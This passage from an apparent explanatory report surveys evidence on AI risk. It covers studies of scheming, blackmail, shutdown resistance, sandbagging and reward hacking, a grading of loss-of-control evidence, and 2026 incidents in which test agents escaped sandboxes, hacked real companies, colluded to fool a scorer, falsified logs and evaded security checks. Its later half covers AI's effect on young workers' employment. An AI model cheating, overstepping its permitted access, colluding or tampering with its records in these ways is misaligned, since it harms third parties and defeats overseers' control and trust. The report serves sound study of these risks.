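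The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Frequent cheating is therefore not an unavoidable result of current methods, which fits the institute's view that training matters. But even low rates add up. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents have such opportunities many times a day. If an agent cheats on 0.8 per cent of opportunities, independently each time, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 is

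$$1-(1-0.008)^{100} \approx 0.55$$

At 4.1 per cent, the chance is over 98 per cent.

A low score has the same weakness as Claude's clean record on blackmail, because a developer could achieve it either by making a model more honest or by training it on situations that resemble the test. A model that does well on one measure may also do badly on another. Gray Swan also tests whether an outsider could take control of agents by hiding hostile instructions in material they read. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that these attacks succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64.7 per cent of the time against Kimi K3.1 Pro.

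Cheating on a task is also far less serious than seeking power. It supports the claim that training can reinforce aims its designers did not intend, but it is weak evidence about whether those aims would lead a model to resist people on a large scale.

### The comparison with ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, July 2025), by a group at the same UK institute, criticises research into scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many scientists thought they were close to talking with animals. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with a chimpanzee he had named Nim Chimpsky. The recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously cueing Nim,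 and that he mostly produced strings of signs until he got what he wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues see four similar faults in work on scheming. It relies on anecdotes, often lacks proper comparisons, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in exaggerated language. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out software. Few accounts mention that a researcher suggested the hiring website and operated the browser.

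The lack of proper comparisons is a more serious problem. In one study of deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to certain questions. The models did, which may show only that they follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar objection to some tests of resistance to shutdown. In these tests, models with conflicting instructions to finish a task and to switch off sometimes kept working. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that a model might behave just as inconsistently if it were told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better.

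Some critics object to the blackmail study because the scenario blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put heavy pressure on the model. They also doubt that its behaviour reveals any stable intention, since the model may have been playing a role, much as an actor can play a gangster convincingly without being likely to commit crimes.

Researchers who defend this work accept much of the advice about comparisons, but say the importance of comparisons depends on the purpose of the test. They are essential for estimating how often a model would misbehave in practice. But if a developer wants to know whether its model always follows its rules, a single failure shows that it does not, however contrived the situation. Anthropic presented the blackmail study as a stress test of that kind. By this reasoning, though, the rates of 65 to 96 per cent that most headlines reported mean very little.

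The defenders also use the comparison with an actor to support their own case. In practice, people deal with the character a model plays, so that character's aims matter for safety whether or not anything lies behind them. This is a strong reply for agents, which may control a real email account rather than the equivalent of an actor's prop gun. Kutasov and colleagues' later work partly supports both sides. It suggests that Claude was acting out a story, as the critics suspected, and that this was a real flaw in its safety training.

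The blogger harrymayne1, who sides with the institute, argues in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that test results influence which problems receive money and researchers. Frightening demonstrations may well attract enough new funding to outweigh any distortion of these priorities. But exaggerated results would eventually damage the field's credibility, and poor tests make it hard to tell whether safety is improving.

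Later work avoids some of these faults. The experiment with AI judges included the kind of comparison that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with more natural temptations, such as the chance to skip a checking step. More reassuringly, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produced failures, so it is not surprising that they found more. Since agents broke into other firms' systems in July 2026, it has been harder to argue that serious misconduct occurs only in invented settings.

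### A verdict of "weakly plausible"

The most systematic attempt to grade this research is Uuk and colleagues' assessment from October 2026. They selected 19 studies relevant to eight properties that could help an AI escape human control. They considered three kinds of validity for each study: whether the test measures what it is supposed to (construct validity), whether it covers the whole property (content validity), and whether the result would hold outside the test (external validity).

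The blackmail study, as a test of self-preservation, illustrates all three. A model with no harmless way to reach its goal may use blackmail to solve that problem, without any concern for its own survival. The test covers responses to sudden crises but not slower ways of staying in operation, such as building up resources. Its invented company may also be too unlike a real one. Uuk and colleagues rated the study "proceed with caution" on all three counts.

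Three raters scored every study as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient on each kind of validity. A single insufficient score made the evidence speculative, mostly cautionary scores made it weak, and mostly reasonable scores made it strong. Uuk and colleagues then called each property plausible or implausible depending on whether the evidence was for or against it, and checked how the verdicts would change with stricter or more generous raters. Some studies cover more than one property, so there are 25 assessments.

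| Property | Assessments | Verdict | With strict raters | With generous raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
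| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (self-copying) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues grade loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", which is not a probability. They don't use a formula to combine the eight verdicts, because nobody knows how the properties would work together. The grade is low mainly because the tests are artificial, rather than because models passed them. No study scored well on external validity.

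All three raters have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause and has an interest in the danger seeming real. Their judgement that the evidence is weak is therefore more persuasive than an alarming one would have been. They reached it even though they favoured influential studies, which are more likely to report striking misbehaviour.

A bigger limitation is that the assessment only covers models released up to mid-2025, so it includes the original blackmail study but neither the follow-up nor the current cheating rates. The verdict on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, looks the most likely to change. It relies heavily on a 2025 study in which models failed tests of it, but a year later Gemini 3.1 Pro identified a possible test in most of its sabotage runs. Still, a model can spot a test without full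 self-knowledge. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a program can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing where its own computer is.

Better tests may not raise the evidence grade much for the most dangerous properties. To find out for certain whether an agent could spread across the internet and survive attempts to remove it, someone would have to let it try. Uuk and colleagues conclude that responsible research may never produce strong evidence on such questions, so one would expect weak evidence whether or not the danger is real.

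## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems

In 2026, several organisations accidentally let AI agents loose on real companies while testing what the agents could do. No responsible researcher would do this deliberately as a study. The incidents lack the comparisons of a good laboratory experiment, but they involved real targets and caused real damage.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

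On 7 July OpenAI began a new round of a hacking test called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use it to retrieve a secret string of characters, or flag. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

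The agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator access to some of its systems, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. They also broke into an application that another organisation ran on a cloud service, and later took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions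 over two and a half days.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI staff began investigating after an alert about odd activity inside the company's network. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) told the public the next day.

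OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier round of the same test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity crashed a shared system. Staff repaired the system, closed the weakness they had found and restarted the tests. At that point the managers in charge of the response still did not know that agents were working together.

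### Why so many agents joined in

In its August account, OpenAI identified four kinds of misaligned behaviour: cheating, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a more detailed picture of the agents' reasoning, based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face.

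Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce correct flags without solving their tasks. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer actually checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and received full marks.

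This was instrumental convergence on a small scale. Agents with different tasks sought the same things, such as passwords and access to more computers, and OpenAI notes that some stopped working on their own tasks to collect them for the group. However, not all of the agents tried to keep themselves running, which is usually listed as a convergent goal. Some deliberately ruined their own chances in the test so that the others could learn about the scorer.

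The project in this incident could continue without any single agent lasting long, which also bears on the objection that an agent's goals end with its session. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access.

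Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. A few refused to take part, and one stopped another from emailing a researcher under false pretences. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

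Their investigation had limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact non-public information, although it did not pay for the work. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done anything worse, and they could not question the main model. Because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model involved in the attack, to analyse them, and could not rule out that it had misreported some of what it read.

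### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth in a batch of transcripts that the review had missed. It then extended the search well beyond its hacking tests, to roughly 481 million transcripts, and found no other incidents as serious.

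All four incidents had the same operational cause. Claude's task was to break into a machine in a fictional setting and retrieve a flag. Its instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, but the tests, built by an outside company called Irregular, were misconfigured and left internet access open. The instructions also did not state which systems were off limits.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
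- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target.
- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after it had been unable to abandon its task.

The Opus 4.7 runs did the most serious damage of the first three. They copied several hundred rows from a live database, and Anthropic later reported that the model had also deleted records. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed anything.

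### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had been wrongly told that it had no internet access, so it had some reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed poor operational security, but it also faulted the models for reasoning in favour of what they were already doing and for being willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

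By September Anthropic had concluded that the behaviour was misaligned. It also admitted that it had used what Claude wrote to make overly strong claims about what Claude believed.

The Mythos 5 case contributed most to this change. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then concluded that everything was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions changed little. It stopped only when the evidence left no doubt that the internet was real.

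In another experiment, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence without the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but something about being in the middle of the task seems to have biased it.

The same method undermined the encouraging result from July. When researchers reran the research model that had stopped its attack, it usually continued, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

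Anthropic found no sign that any of its models had tried to hide what they did, work with other agents, or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. That makes the incidents less alarming than OpenAI's. However, when Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, it missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's biased reasoning led the monitor to conclude, as the model had, that the setting was simulated.

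### The UK, Meta and Google cases

On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. Agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of these actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious one, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm.

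The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute had given the agents internet access on purpose this time and had not explicitly told them what they must not do with it.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

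### Four questions about the incidents

The table compares the cases that investigators have described in most detail.

| Case | Was the agent told to attack something? | Did it have evidence that the target was real? | Did it hide anything? | Could people stop it and repair the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Yes, a test program | Yes, and many wrote that the attack was out of bounds | Yes, mostly from automated checks | Yes, after days of damage |
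| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes, a fictional company | Yes, but it explained the evidence away | No sign of it | The repository removed the package after about an hour |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, a fictional company | Yes, and it recognised this | No sign of it | Nobody noticed until Anthropic's review |
| Anthropic's research model | Yes, a fictional company | Yes, and it eventually accepted this | No sign of it | It stopped by itself |
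| UK tests | Yes, a hacking challenge | It had open internet access | It tried to manipulate outsiders | Yes, about an hour after discovery |

Every agent was told to attack something, so none of these cases shows an agent turning to hacking during ordinary office work. But the instruction covered only the test and didn't give the agents permission to break into systems outside it.

Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed the exercise included it. When researchers reran parts of the attack with added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often, which suggests that a clearer instruction might have prevented the damage. That explanation does not fit OpenAI's agents, whose instructions told them to use one particular weakness. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task.

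At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in falsifying small parts of it. The agents also often tried to get past automated security checks at Hugging Face and OpenAI. They rarely tried to deceive people, and those attempts were fairly weak, such as attaching a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change in Hugging Face's code. Wanting to fool a scorer is less worrying than wanting to fool a supervisor, but the difference is smaller in practice because supervisors and investigators depend on the same records.

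People could stop an incident once they knew about it, but finding out took much longer, more than a week at OpenAI and about seven months for Anthropic's January incident. Repairs also took time. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and rebuilt the systems the agents had taken over. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on the research model and its relatives, but six days later it found another version still in use. Some harm is hard to reverse because the agents had copied parts of Hugging Face's private data to public pages, where others could have seen it.

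### Why the incidents don't give a rate

Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The UK institute found 10 among 122, or about one in 12. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, mainly because Anthropic included every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it had any reason to try, while the institute counted attempts at challenges in which agents had internet access from the start. Neither figure measures the chance that an agent will attack a real system when it has the opportunity and a motive.

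Anthropic tried to get closer to that figure by recreating the Mythos 5 scenario in an actual simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted only after writing that the setting was simulated, and this time they were right. As with other laboratory tests, the rates may therefore not match how often the models would act this way in real systems.

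Such break-ins are probably far rarer in everyday products. OpenAI built a test based on the incident and found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Both companies were studying their own models, after the incidents. Their findings are less reassuring about unreleased models, which companies test and use internally.

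There may be other cases that nobody has found. Anthropic's first search missed one, and the organisations it contacted had not noticed the break-ins. But METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders, so this doesn't happen wherever people test agents.

### Publicity, carelessness or loss of control

The most cynical reading of the incidents, that they were publicity, doesn't explain why Hugging Face disclosed the attack before anyone had connected it to OpenAI, or why a government institute embarrassed itself with a similar report. The case for that reading is that a model that can break into a technology company is obviously powerful, and that Amodei used the OpenAI break-in to argue for rules that critics think would benefit Anthropic. But the attention also cost OpenAI millions of dollars, according to *The Hugging Face hack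 is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), and the company paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Anthropic's later accounts of its own incidents were less flattering than the first.

A milder version of this suspicion is more reasonable, because the companies hold most of the evidence and choose how to present it. Independent investigators can only partly correct for that. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff, but apparently had not published its findings by early December. Its November report on how Anthropic uses AI in research was a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic,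 Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the risk report itself.

Others see an ordinary failure of containment by careless firms, and there is plenty of evidence for this. OpenAI overlooked several warnings and ran the test without the software it uses elsewhere to monitor agents' reasoning. It estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had properly checked that internet access was off. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if access had been off.

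Carelessness explains why the agents had the opportunity, but not why some models take such opportunities far more often than others. In November Anthropic gave six Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened test environments. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused resources outside its permitted area in 25.8 per cent of scenarios, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 per cent for the newest models, although all six faced the same weaknesses. Carelessness is also a weaker explanation for what happened at OpenAI, where the agents broke out through flaws that nobody had known about.

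The third reading is that these were early cases of loss of control. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and Scientific American saw a growing problem of control in the UK case. This reading fits the fact that agents recognised a limit and went past it, and that a company didn't know for more than a week what hundreds of its agents were doing. It fits less well with the agents' narrow aims. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a better score on a test, and Claude never pursued anything beyond its exercise. Ordinary security measures, such as cancelling passwords, shut the agents out of Hugging Face. The agents also showed poor judgement, spending days attacking a company to solve a problem that did not exist. An AI would have to be much more capable than these agents to keep power over people.

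The July incident can be read as both carelessness and loss of control, since OpenAI's agents were misaligned and its safeguards were too weak to contain them. On Stix and colleagues' scale, it was more serious than a deviation and close to a mild case of bounded loss of control, but far from strict loss of control. This is because the agents did real damage to other organisations, but people were able to end the incident.

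## What employment records show so far

There is far better data on job loss than on loss of control. Payroll companies and statistical offices count millions of workers every month, while researchers studying loss of control have to rely on tests set in invented workplaces and a handful of accidents. None of the main employment studies finds that AI has caused mass unemployment, but they disagree about whether it has already made it harder for young people to start a career.

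### The 19 per cent gap for young workers

The study that people cite most often as evidence of harm uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed several million full-time workers at firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, split them into five groups, and compared how employment in each had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

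Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent. Even in the most exposed group it rose by about 4 per cent, so there is no sign of economy-wide displacement. Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Compared with where it would be if it had kept pace, employment in the exposed jobs is therefore lower by

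$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 0.19$$

Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The 19 per cent measures how far young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell behind their employment in less exposed ones, not the share who lost their jobs. Suppose 1,000 people aged 22 to 25 worked in exposed jobs in November 2022 and another 1,000 in less exposed ones. By June 2026 the numbers would be 890 and 1,100. The exposed group would then be 210 people, or 19 per cent, smaller than the other, though it shrank by only 110. The remaining 100 of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed group.

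Employers need not have dismissed anyone, either. About 250 of the original 1,000 workers turn 26 each year and leave the age group, whether or not they keep their jobs. If nobody else leaves, employers have to take on 250 young workers a year to keep the number steady. If they take on only 219, the number falls to about 890 by June 2026. By then roughly nine in ten of the original workers have turned 26, so most of the 890 are different people.

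Firms seem to have hired fewer young workers for the jobs most exposed to AI, rather than dismissing more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured hiring separately from departures, whether workers quit or were dismissed, and found that the difference was in hiring. Young workers in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave, and their departure rate fell at least as much as the rate in the least exposed jobs. A wave of dismissals would have raised it. There may be exceptions, since Hyman and colleagues' study of unemployment claims in California found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

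The shortfall is also small compared with the whole workforce. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates these figures monthly, people aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 per cent of the jobs in its sample in November 2022. About 57 per cent of that age group worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. The missing jobs therefore come to roughly

$$0.074 \times 0.57 \times 0.21 \approx 0.009$$

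or just under 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample. A shortfall of that size can be serious for one age group and barely visible in national totals.

On a consistent measure, the gap has widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent, a slower rise than some reports suggest. The Indian Express compares the 19 per cent with 13 per cent a year earlier, but the 13 per cent came from a different calculation that adjusts for what was happening at each firm.

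### How much of the gap is due to AI

The best evidence that AI plays a part comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether Claude's users hand over a whole task or work through it with the model. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over. Where that kind of use was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 10 per cent lower at ages 22 to 25 and about 4 per cent lower at ages 26 to 30, with little or no difference among older workers. Collaborative use showed no such pattern and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

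Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can readily replace what people learn from textbooks but not what they learn on the job, and that new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge. This explanation is reasonable, but the usage data cover Claude's users in general, not the employers in the payroll records.

Education is the biggest complication because exposed jobs tend to require degrees, so anything else that hurt young graduates would look like an effect of AI. The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from November 2022 to June 2026, using firms with records going back to 2018.

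| Age | No adjustment | Adjusted for education | Adjusted for education, interest rates and remote work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 | −8.0 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 | −4.4 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 | −3.1 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 | −2.9 |

Only the −17.9 is clearly different from zero. The −9.1 is borderline, and chance could account for all the others. Whether adjusting for education is right depends on why education matters. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. But if AI replaces what a degree teaches, the adjustment removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

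Another difficulty is that the trends began before ChatGPT. By mid-2020, during the pandemic, young workers' employment in exposed jobs had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs, compared with 2018 and 2019. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic gain, and that reversal was nearly complete by November 2022. The remaining 17 points need another explanation. The *Canaries Dashboard* adds that with the fullest set of adjustments, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier part. That would be unsurprising, since chatbots in 2023 could do little of any job without human help.

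ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and the study leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with a large Census Bureau survey for 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was only 2 points, which chance could explain, against 13 in the payroll data. But in professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources were similar, at 21 and 23 points. The results differed mainly in education, health and public administration, and changes in how the bureau weights its survey may account for part of that. The gap is therefore credible for offices, but 19 per cent is a poor estimate for the whole country.

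Other government records offer some support. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) notes that Tucker, a Census Bureau economist, found less hiring of young workers in industries exposed to AI immediately after ChatGPT's release. After adjustment, however, some of that trend may also have started earlier.

### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

If employers are hiring fewer young people, one might expect more graduates to be out of work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in the monthly household survey that the US government uses to measure unemployment. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education, comparing the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. Summer matters because new graduates look for their first jobs then, and their unemployment rate is nearly two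 percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

Fairlie and Wu found nothing unusual in unemployment among recent college graduates. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) reports a rate of 7.3 per cent for summer 2026, compared with 6.3 per cent in 2022 and 7.8 per cent in 2024. Official unemployment counts only people who have recently looked for work, so Fairlie and Wu also tried including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching. This raised the rate by almost two percentage points but still showed no significant increase in 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment also had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees.

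This result and the payroll gap can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose that of the 210 missing workers in the example above, 190 found work in shops, warehouses or care homes, 10 went back to university, and 10 are looking for a job. The payroll comparison still shows a shortfall of 210, but the number of unemployed people rises by only 10 in a group of about 2,000. That raises the unemployment rate by half a percentage point, which a household survey could easily miss.

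In that example, the unemployment rate would not show most of the harm. Someone who trained as a data analyst and now stacks shelves is employed, but not in the career they expected to start. The payroll data only partly fit this example, because total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2 per cent while employment in every older age group grew. Young people may have found work at firms outside the sample, or in part-time jobs that the main figures exclude.

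The comparison with young people who lack degrees also has a weakness. Many bank tellers, receptionists and office clerks don't have degrees, yet AI can do much of their work. In occupations with few graduates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the most exposed jobs shrank while the least exposed grew, and the difference extended to workers as old as 30. If AI is holding back both groups, comparing one with the other hides some of its effect. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be the cause because unemployment has risen among young people with and without degrees, and that argument has the same weakness. But Fairlie and Wu's comparison with earlier summers avoids this problem and rules out anything like a collapse.

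### Evidence from the whole workforce and from Denmark

Studies of workers of all ages also disagree. Moder and Pommer (2026), in *AI and the US labour market*, a short study for the European Central Bank, sorted US occupations by the risk that AI will replace people rather than help them. A computer programmer and a computer science teacher, for instance, have the same basic exposure to AI, but the teacher's risk is lower because AI complements more of the work. Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by more than 4 per cent in high-risk jobs, such as graphic design, and rose by 13 per cent in low-risk ones, such as electrical work. Allowing for differences between industries, they estimate that employment growth was about 15 percentage points lower in high-risk jobs. They found no significant effect on wages.

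These results look more alarming than those of the payroll study, which found growth even in the most exposed occupations. The starting date is probably one reason. Moder and Pommer count from 2019, so their figures include the pandemic and nearly three years before ChatGPT, though they find that the gap grew faster after its release. Their measure also covers older forms of AI, such as image recognition, and they don't know which employers use AI. High-risk jobs fell from 35 to 33 per cent of total employment over the six years, which is more a shift between occupations than a loss of work.

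For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their chatbot use and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Because only some employers encouraged chatbot use, they could compare similar workers who used chatbots to different degrees. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and their estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Users saved only about 3 per cent of their time.

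That is better evidence about cause and effect than any comparison of exposed and unexposed jobs. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when most people used chatbots to draft text and few could delegate a job lasting several hours. The evidence also mostly covers people already in work, whereas the American payroll data suggest that people trying to get hired are the ones having trouble.

The Budget Lab at Yale University and the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, examined whether Americans were changing occupations unusually fast. Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market* (2025) describes how they compared the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release with the same stretch after the arrival of office computers in 1984 and the internet in 1996, and with an ordinary period starting in 2016. The mix of occupations was not changing much faster than in the earlier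 periods, and the changes had begun in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. The comparison, which ends in 2025, is good evidence against a sudden transformation of work. It is weak evidence about young people, because a shortfall of under 1 per cent of jobs, all in one age group, would hardly affect such a measure.

### Call centres

Answering customers' questions is one of the jobs chatbots seem best suited to. In the payroll data, the number of customer service representatives under 31 has fallen noticeably since November 2022, while the number of older ones has grown. The pattern is much the same for software developers. Among home health aides, whose work is mostly physical and personal, the youngest group has grown fastest.

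The age pattern among customer service representatives suggests that employers are hiring fewer beginners. If companies were simply closing the call centres where many representatives work, older staff would be losing their jobs too. Some of the growth among older staff may be people who turned 31 and kept their jobs.

The payroll figures don't distinguish the effect of AI from the effect of moving calls to countries with lower wages, such as the Philippines. Companies can save money by automating calls, moving them abroad, or doing both. AI may even help lower-wage countries at first, if it makes their less experienced staff good enough to take over work from richer countries. When an employer automates calls and moves them abroad at the same time, a laid-off worker in Ohio can't tell which change eliminated the job, and economists often can't determine it either.

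### Why it is hard to blame or clear AI

Fortune (2026) reports that critics of the payroll study attribute weak entry-level hiring to other changes that preceded or coincided with ChatGPT's release. Economists at Google point to interest rates, which the US central bank began raising in March 2022. Critics have also pointed to technology firms' heavy hiring during the pandemic and to the shift of millions of people to working from home.

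Some of these explanations fit the data better than others. Higher interest rates, for instance, hit construction hard, although AI can do little of that work. Adjusting for them leaves the gap for young workers almost unchanged, but the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate rises before 2020 and may miss some of the effect on office jobs. The gap has also kept widening since rates began to fall. It remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude either technology firms or computer occupations at all firms.

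Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation for the fall in junior hiring. The Harvard economist David Deming favours this explanation, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), because junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT's release. Firms may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely see in person, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between unemployment in 2026 and remote work.

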